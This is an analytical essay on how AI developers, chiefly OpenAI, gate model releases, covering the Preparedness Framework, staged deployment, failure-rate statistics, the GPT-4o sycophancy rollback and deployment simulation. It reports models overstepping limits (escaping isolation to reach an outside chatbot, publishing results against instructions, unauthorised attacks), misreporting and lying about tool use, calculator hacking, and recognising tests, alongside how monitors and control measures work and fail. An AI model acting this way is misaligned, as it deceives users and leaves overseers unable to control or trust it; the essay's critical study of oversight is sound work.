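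The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the kinds of protection against misuse that OpenAI lists, but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". I think this lack of clarity is the framework's main weakness as a check before release.

 The thresholds for danger are fairly concrete, while the standard for safety is a phrase that the company interprets for itself.

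OpenAI also chooses which dangers to track. Version 1 had a Critical threshold for persuasion, but version 2 dropped the category on the ground that its harms do not fit the definition of severe. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and wanted persuasion kept at least as a subject of research. The category has partly returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later companion document that the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. That document includes harmful manipulation among its risks and counts harms of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests before it, so the main check on this danger comes after the public has the model.

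### Research

An OpenAI model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and again before external release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November 2026 paper about managing frontier risk. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them.

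At the research stage, only researchers use the model, on computer systems that OpenAI has cut off from the internet. The company does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly a fifth of what the monitored models use.

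Almost everything can still be undone at this stage, provided the model stays inside the developer's systems. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but that doesn't include the time people take to decide. On 20 September 2026, a model in training exploited a badly configured address-lookup service to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause a job within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they could rule out a false alarm. If this alert had that priority, they missed the deadline by a wide margin.

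OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It covers technical safeguards, working practices and investigations of incidents. A full safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers break that claim into smaller ones and attach test results or other evidence to each, so that a reviewer can see which are poorly supported. For now, full safety cases are more an aim than a requirement. OpenAI calls them "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

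### Staff and outside testers

Once a model passes its first review, OpenAI's employees can use it for ordinary work outside the isolated systems. The model may then have access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions, replays records of earlier programming work to see how it behaves, and checks how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it will use in the public version. If something goes wrong, the company can withdraw the model from staff, but it cannot take back a secret that the model has already sent outside the company. IT Brief UK describes one model that OpenAI redeployed with stronger controls after failures in internal use.

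METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests timed for the public launch come too late, because a model could sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company while only staff were using it. People outside would bear the risk without knowing that the model existed. OpenAI's reviews of 2026 meet part of this objection. The older framework meets it only in places. For a model at the High level for cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. For self-improvement it requires only security controls, although a model that speeds up AI research does most of that work inside the company.

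Outside testing comes next, or sometimes earlier. In its framework, OpenAI promises independent tests only where it thinks they are warranted and finds them "available and feasible". It has since gone further for its most capable models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who will work on OpenAI's premises. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the access looked much more restricted than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The assessors can publish faults they find, subject to those rules, but the framework leaves the release decision to OpenAI's leadership. Governments have also asked companies to delay or limit some releases.

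### Selected customers, then everyone

In a limited release, the company relies partly on knowing who its users are. OpenAI offers stronger abilities to approved security specialists through a programme called Daybreak, and to approved life scientists through a model called Rosalind. Under the framework, gradual release to wider groups is itself a safeguard, and careful monitoring for abuse is the evidence that it works. If a customer misuses the model, the company can close the account. But a few hundred approved specialists are unlikely to reveal what millions of strangers will try, so good results at this stage are weak evidence of how the next one will go.

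Before general release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes a system card. It also reviews the alerts that monitoring raised while staff used the model. After release, AI agents and human investigators look for misuse across many accounts at once, which can expose a pattern that no single conversation would reveal. OpenAI can still ban users, tighten filters or withdraw the version, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model's answers.

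### The first Critical model

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold in the summer of 2026. In July, one of its research models broke into Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a different model, Astra, which it was preparing for release. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent, and promised to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing.

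On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its whole rulebook. OpenAI said, more mildly, that it needed an approach that built on the framework and went beyond it.

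OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model was Critical and described the safeguards it required. OpenAI had never given a model that label before. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra the same month.

The threshold clearly led OpenAI to delay valuable work and spend heavily on security. But OpenAI did not follow version 2 to the letter. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet eleven days after the August warning it still described the update as future work. Version 2 also calls for halting development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. OpenAI could answer that in August it had only failed to rule out Critical ability, and that it had defined the safeguards by the time it confirmed the finding. That reading is reasonable, but OpenAI wrote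 the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. Gangwar writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the release.

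Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had fallen short of the company's standard in alignment tests. *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, describes two faults. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing tasks without the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools and services even when this was risky. The two faults are worse together because a user who gets a false report may never learn that the model overstepped.

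Under the framework, OpenAI may argue that a High or Critical model can be trusted to follow instructions and shows very little deception. These results would have undermined that argument, although neither fault is a dangerous ability of the kind listed in the framework's table.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company itself made it. Jackson describes the decision as seemingly unilateral and wants governments to judge whether such models are safe enough to release. The cancellation came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson answers the suspicion that OpenAI was seeking publicity by saying that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

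The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's gate can block a release even when doing so costs the company money, but one refusal doesn't show that it blocks every release it should. On the day the cancellation became public, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, which had passed the gate weeks earlier. In simulations, that model had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models and invented false identities to deceive software developers. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but according to Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, it also attacked targets it had described as real.

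The Associated Press headline *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) calls the decision a delay, which fits OpenAI's plans better than "cancelled" because the company said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while working on the faults. GPT-6.2 Astra has since come out. If OpenAI followed that plan, Astra's improvements would come from later training and safeguards, and the most useful evidence for outsiders would be its scores on the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

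### Anthropic's limits on release

In 2026, Anthropic stopped at a limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected outside users. In November it paused general release of all its new frontier models (its most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve. OpenAI had held back one model because of its behavior, whereas Anthropic paused because of a weakness in the protection around its models.

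Such a pause keeps a model away from most people who would misuse it, but also from everyone else. It does less to address METR's concern, since staff can keep using models that the public cannot, and outsiders then have less chance to discover what those models can do. Anthropic also decides for itself when the filters are good enough. Its record may justify some trust. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the highest overall grade of the companies assessed, though OpenAI scored higher on risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades.

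### When a rival goes first

Those failing grades matter to the careful companies too, because OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower its safeguards in that area only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announces the change, stays more protective than the rival, and shares information to support that claim.

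The reasoning resembles that behind OpenAI's final decision on GPT-2, when the company counted only the danger that the full model would add to what was already public. If a terrorist can get the same help elsewhere, a strict filter at OpenAI prevents little harm and inconveniences honest users. This argument holds when attackers would just swap one model for the other, but it fails if they can use both, or if OpenAI's model is better at some step that the rival's handles poorly.

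The clause also lets a careful developer weaken its safeguards because a rival is careless. If every developer adopted it, each could lower its safeguards to just above the worst on the market, as long as it judged the extra risk to be small. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay above the rival's would slow this decline but not stop it. The clause does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival later improves.

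Competition puts pressure on the checks before release even when nobody invokes the clause. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and then two further models, with GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. The British findings on one version appeared when the next was only weeks from release. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that more frequent releases required automated tests that could keep up, with slower and deeper studies only from time to time. Automated tests are a sensible response to a fast schedule, but the company also chooses how fast to release its models.

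### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up its remaining controls, including the ability to recall the model. OpenAI treats publishing the weights as a change that may require new reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, even if the model has been available online for months. The same people make the decision. The tests should also account for attackers training the model further.

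Once a model's weights are published, monitoring and trusted access, two of the framework's three defences against malicious users, no longer work, and users can train away the model's refusals. The developer has to rely on the model's lack of dangerous abilities, perhaps because the developer kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data. But OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. It can respond when somebody finds a way to get more out of a hosted model, but if it publishes the weights, the judgement it made on the day of release has to remain correct for as long as copies exist.

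*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers misuse in biology and cybersecurity relatively low-stakes for hosted models, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the developer can then withdraw the model. The argument for iterative deployment relies on the same reasoning, but a developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights. Publication can also weaken other companies' gates. If a developer publishes a High model with poor safeguards, OpenAI's clause about rivals could apply indefinitely, because the model would remain available.

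Stealing a model's weights has much the same result as publishing them, except that the thief may keep the copy secret. OpenAI therefore encrypts unreleased weights and requires security controls for High models while they are still in development, including strict limits on which employees can access them.

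## What live use reveals that earlier tests miss

Every decision to move a model to its next stage depends on tests, and a test without failures proves less than most people would guess. Suppose a developer holds 10,000 test conversations with a new model without a failure. The model could still fail in about three of every 10,000 conversations, or 300,000 times in a billion.

### What a clean test proves

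If a model fails in a proportion p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the shortcut, which they call the rule of three, to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody saw in the trials.

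| Test conversations, all clean | Highest failure rate the test leaves open | Failures per billion conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the ceiling, or zero. But the ceiling is much higher for small groups of users. If only 100 of the 10,000 test conversations involve someone in mental distress, the ceiling for such conversations is 3 per cent, because only those 100 count towards it.

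When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The same questions apply to AI. The 3/n ceiling holds only if the graders would have recognised every failure and the test conversations were a fair sample of real ones. Otherwise the true failure rate can be much higher. Tests missed the best-documented failures of recent years more for these reasons than because the failures were rare.

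Developers can learn more from a small test by asking each question many times. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth, so each question has its own probability of producing a bad answer, even if the first answer was fine. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate these probabilities and focus on the ten riskiest questions. After a suitable transformation, the highest probabilities rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. The researchers extend that line to predict how likely the worst question in a much larger set is to produce a bad answer.

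Researchers tested this forecasting method on Anthropic models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk across 90,000 questions, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. That margin is wide, but the forecasts can warn a developer about a failure before it happens. The method still depends on the test questions resembling the ones people ask after release.

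### Tests that differ from real use

Developers write many pre-release tests by hand or build them from prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These tests are good for finding out how a model behaves under pressure, but they are a poor guide to how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

What counts as ordinary use also changes. In 2025 OpenAI admitted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year before, and that its safety work had not made this a main concern. Live use was not the only way to discover this risk. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, traces the worry back to 2020, when OpenAI staff were debating Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide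 artificial friends. Replika's users were becoming dependent on these friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

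Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one, but other evidence suggests that some do. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable. A model may behave better in a test than in real use because it expects a grader, or worse because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation is real.

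Some harms build up over weeks, and a test that grades one reply at a time will miss them however many replies it covers. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI looked for slow effects on users' emotional wellbeing by surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and following 981 recruits who used it daily for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have used it more. Still, the study shows that a developer can look for slow harms by following about a thousand volunteers for a month.

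### From a complaint to a changed model

After release, automatic classifiers can screen far more conversations than people could read, but when a failure is very rare, most of the conversations they flag can be false alarms. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million contain a failure, and that a classifier flags 90 of them along with 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Investigators then have about 1,090 conversations to read, and about one in twelve contains a real failure. If the failure were a hundred times rarer, they would find about one real case among a thousand false alarms.

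Classifiers also detect only what someone has built them to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

User reports can fill such gaps, because people complain about things that nobody at the company thought to monitor. But they rarely complain about a fault they enjoy. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a number of emails from delighted users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman passed the emails on, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, later said that this was how the company first noticed the new behaviour.

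Once investigators have a suspicious case, they look for others like it, try to reproduce the fault and work out which change to the model caused it. If they can reproduce the fault, they can test every later model for it. These tests are the most lasting benefit of the process, though a test built from one incident may be so narrow that a model can pass it and still have the underlying fault.

Repairing the model takes longer, since the developer has to retrain and retest it. In the meantime, the developer can change the system prompt (the standing instructions a hosted model receives before each conversation) or roll back to an earlier version. A rollback can work even if nobody understands the fault, as long as the earlier version doesn't have it.

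### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered its users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes the probable cause. In the last stage of training, the company scores a model's replies on several measures and adjusts the model to produce more replies that score well. For this update, it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and made changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main measure, which had been keeping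 sycophancy in check.

The update did well on nearly every test OpenAI ran before release, including the company's standard sets of questions. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions and the company compares the results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

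The objections came from staff who had simply talked to the model. OpenAI says that some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate people and keep them talking, and that staff had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI's tests had found the fault and its managers overruled the findings.

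OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from trial users, and that this was "the wrong call". Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that those rules had "an entire section" on the subject. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. Adler wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI had not run the right tests.

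A larger trial would probably not have helped, because asking more users whether they liked the update would have given OpenAI more evidence for the wrong conclusion. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

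| April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Watched early use and feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on Sunday 27 | Changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

General release exposed the problem quickly because some users complained loudly and in public. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The A/B test had recorded ratings, preferences and return visits, none of which captured this kind of ridicule. OpenAI could have heard the same objections by inviting a few thousand users to try the update and say what they thought.

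It has since planned to do so in some cases, through a trial stage that users can choose to join. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to give more weight to hands-on testers, to announce even small updates with their known limitations, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. All of these sensible changes apply before general release.

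The rollback removed the worst of the flattery but not all of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI restored a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. The late-March version was better at mathematics, science and programming than the one before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose the improvement. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate people and pushed back against delusions.

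Reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since usage records include no comparison group. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

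At rates like these, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania and fifteen with signs of attachment. OpenAI could have found such people much earlier in a modest sample if it had looked.

The commercial pressure that contributed to the update's release continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

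### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI found a different kind of fault without a public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on hard problems for long periods without help. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it and monitored what it did.

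Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction and went back to the user. This model often kept trying, and sometimes acted outside the limits that staff had set. Once, it published its results on a public website, although its instructions were to report them only inside the company. Another time, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself.

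OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour because they suited models that worked for shorter periods. Its safeguards checked one action at a time, so they could miss a long series of individually acceptable actions that added up to something nobody would have approved.

The company paused access and made several changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions.
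- It built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a clearer view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then tested the model again in a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The company restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

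OpenAI gives a good account of a monitoring process that worked, but it includes almost no numbers. It did not say how many sessions staff had run, how many went wrong or how long the pause lasted, so outsiders cannot estimate a failure rate before or after the changes. The replay also tested mainly whether the safeguards could catch the model's attempts, and much less whether the attempts had stopped. Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for the pause but warned that patching each failure as it appears may leave the underlying problem in place.

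Some effects also reached people outside the company, even though use was limited. OpenAI quickly withdrew the material its model had published, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited it, though this did no obvious harm.

OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but the episode supports only part of that practice. Real use revealed what tests had missed, but the users were a limited group of employees, and the company could stop all their use at once. Nothing in the episode suggests that OpenAI would have learned more, or learned it more safely, by giving the model to the public.

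### Replaying old conversations

A developer can also learn from real use before anyone has used the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a way to do this, which OpenAI announced in June 2026 as Deployment Simulation.

The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model, remove details that identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, they grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

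The team tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The best evidence comes from GPT-5.4, because the team registered two sets of forecasts before looking at the results. It registered the first set on 6 March, before the release, and a revised set on 20 April, after the release, when it had improved the simulation.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
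|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The simulation did worst on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums but acts as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The simulation also predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, a particular concern after the events of 2025, but the rate rose to three times the forecast.

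OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the releases, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 15 or 7. Williams and colleagues also compared the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change for 12 of the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The older tests were right for 7, about as many as expected by chance. When the researchers included smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older tests in 16.

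For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared the simulation with a much simpler prediction, that every rate would stay where it had been with GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. Where rates changed a lot, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories. The previous model was often a good guide to the next, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that lessons carry over when progress is gradual, though developers most need a warning when the previous model is a poor guide.

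The simulation also reduces the problem of models recognising tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5 per cent of both the real and the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests.

Outside auditors may find this harder. Li and colleagues found that transcripts from different companies' models differ in how realistic they look, and that rewriting the last few messages with another model does not remove the difference. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models, which usually only the developer has. When the OpenAI team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An auditor could still use such forecasts to find the larger problems.

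The method has limits that a larger sample would not remove. It generates a single reply, so it cannot show how a month of conversations affects a person. It covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and the main study left out business customers, software that uses the API, and conversations with attached files. It also relies on what people asked the old model, but they may ask a more capable one for quite different things.

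OpenAI also does not expect the method to measure failures that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding an unknown kind of failure is harder still, because the audit may need several examples to reveal a pattern. For GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed that it would need ten, and calculated that with about 700,000 conversations they could reliably find only new failures that occurred in at least 0.003 per cent of replies. A failure just below that rate could happen nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies.

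Agents, which act through tools instead of just answering, are harder to simulate because an unreleased model could do real damage if the researchers ran it on live systems. The team used another model to imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had enough background information, a model acting as judge could not reliably tell the imitation from the real thing. Before staff began using GPT-5.5, the simulation showed that it was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A developer could therefore look for some of these failures before internal deployment as well.

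### How much general release adds

OpenAI could probably have caught the flattering GPT-4o by replaying old conversations, if the method had existed and someone had graded the replies for sycophancy. The fault appeared in ordinary single replies and was common enough for users to notice within a day or two. Calculator hacking, a comparable fault, was new and fairly common when it appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their audit would have exposed it before release. One success in hindsight is limited evidence, but it suggests that testing can catch a common fault before the public encounters it.

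Failures too rare for any simulation are the best argument for general release, but a developer may be able to find them without releasing the model to all its users. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, it needs about 30 million conversations, by the same calculation as the 3/n ceiling. If a service handles a billion conversations a week, that is 3 per cent of one week's traffic. The developer would have to choose those users at random and be able to recognise the failure. If it cannot, releasing the model to the other 97 per cent will cause more failures without helping the developer learn about them.

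Simulations cannot fully replace live use, because each one needs recent conversations with a model that people already use. New abilities also lead people to invent uses that don't appear in earlier conversations. Releasing a model in stages can reveal these uses while few people have it, and longer pauses between stages would give harms that develop slowly time to appear.

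## Whether public release is an experiment on users

A developer that gives a new model to some of its users and then watches how they fare is doing something very like research on human beings. Critics of iterative deployment call it an uncontrolled experiment on people who never agreed to take part. They claim both that a release is an experiment and that it lacks the controls of a good one, and either claim could be true without the other.

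### What makes an experiment

In an experiment, someone deliberately changes something to find out what effects the change will have. The experiment is controlled if the experimenter also compares the people who get the change with similar people who don't, decides beforehand which outcomes to measure, and sets a rule for when to stop.

| Feature | Does a general release have it? |
|---|---|
| An intervention | Yes. The developer gives people a new model, often in place of the one they were using |
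| Uncertainty about the effects | Yes. It is part of OpenAI's argument for releasing early |
| Intent to learn | Yes under iterative deployment, alongside the intent to make money |
| A comparison group | Seldom. Most users get the model at about the same time |
| Outcomes fixed in advance | Seldom. Developers look for known kinds of misuse and otherwise wait for complaints |
| A stopping rule | Seldom. The developer can withdraw a hosted model, but decides when to do so as it goes along |

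The charge is therefore mostly right as a description, with partial exceptions. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI's researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, so they had fixed some outcomes in advance, but these concerned the model's replies, not the people reading them. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model more flattering, had a comparison group, but OpenAI did not measure flattery in that test.

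Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental while people have little experience of operating it. Google's computerised glasses met this definition, whereas a new bridge of a known design does not. The same technology can be experimental in some uses and not others. He writes that after fifty years nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, but that storing its waste for up to 10,000 years still is. By the same standard, a chatbot may be experimental as somebody's daily confidant even if it is a familiar tool for drafting letters.

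Intent to learn is an awkward criterion for judging a public release. Suppose two companies release identical chatbots, but only one studies what happens to its users. By that criterion, only that company is experimenting, yet both sets of users run the same risk, and the unstudied users will probably wait longer for problems to be fixed. If experimenting were the only thing wrong, a developer could avoid blame by not studying its users. The serious objection must be to exposing people to poorly understood risks, which both companies do.

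### Society as a laboratory

The idea that new technology turns the public into experimental subjects predates chatbots. Van de Poel traces it to *Ethics in Engineering*, a textbook by Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger first published in 1983. They called engineering a form of social experimentation because nobody can fully predict what a technology will do once people use it, and concluded that engineers need the informed consent of those affected.

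In *Society as a laboratory*, the sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) argue that society lets scientists be wrong because failed experiments are supposed to stay inside the laboratory, where researchers can interrupt or reverse them, or keep the damage too small to matter. This justification fails when the only way to test a technology is to use it.

One of their examples is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, which began when somebody used a candle to look for leaks. A major reactor safety study the year before had not considered that burning cable insulation could start a serious accident. When engineers tested other plants for this kind of fire risk, they found unexpected weaknesses in almost every American reactor. They learned something valuable from the accident that their theory had left out, but the theory was meant to prevent accidents.

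Krohn and Weyer also discuss dioxin, a poison that formed as a by-product in weedkillers. Workers developed skin disorders in 1949. The German manufacturer Boehringer changed its process and in 1957 wrote to warn producers around the world, but somebody at the American company Dow filed the letter and forgot it. Production by the old method grew, and by 1962 customers were falling ill too. When Dow later faced lawsuits, one accusation was that it had done no research on long-term exposure. Krohn and Weyer answer that "the exposure was the research process".

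Calling this an experiment stretches the word, since Dow was not trying to learn anything. By the paper's own definition, an experiment needs hypotheses about what will happen, a situation arranged so that somebody can test them and observe the effects, and an organised research process connected to scientific institutions. Different people can supply these parts. Where there is no organised research at all, the paper's preferred term is "hazardous evolutionary changes".

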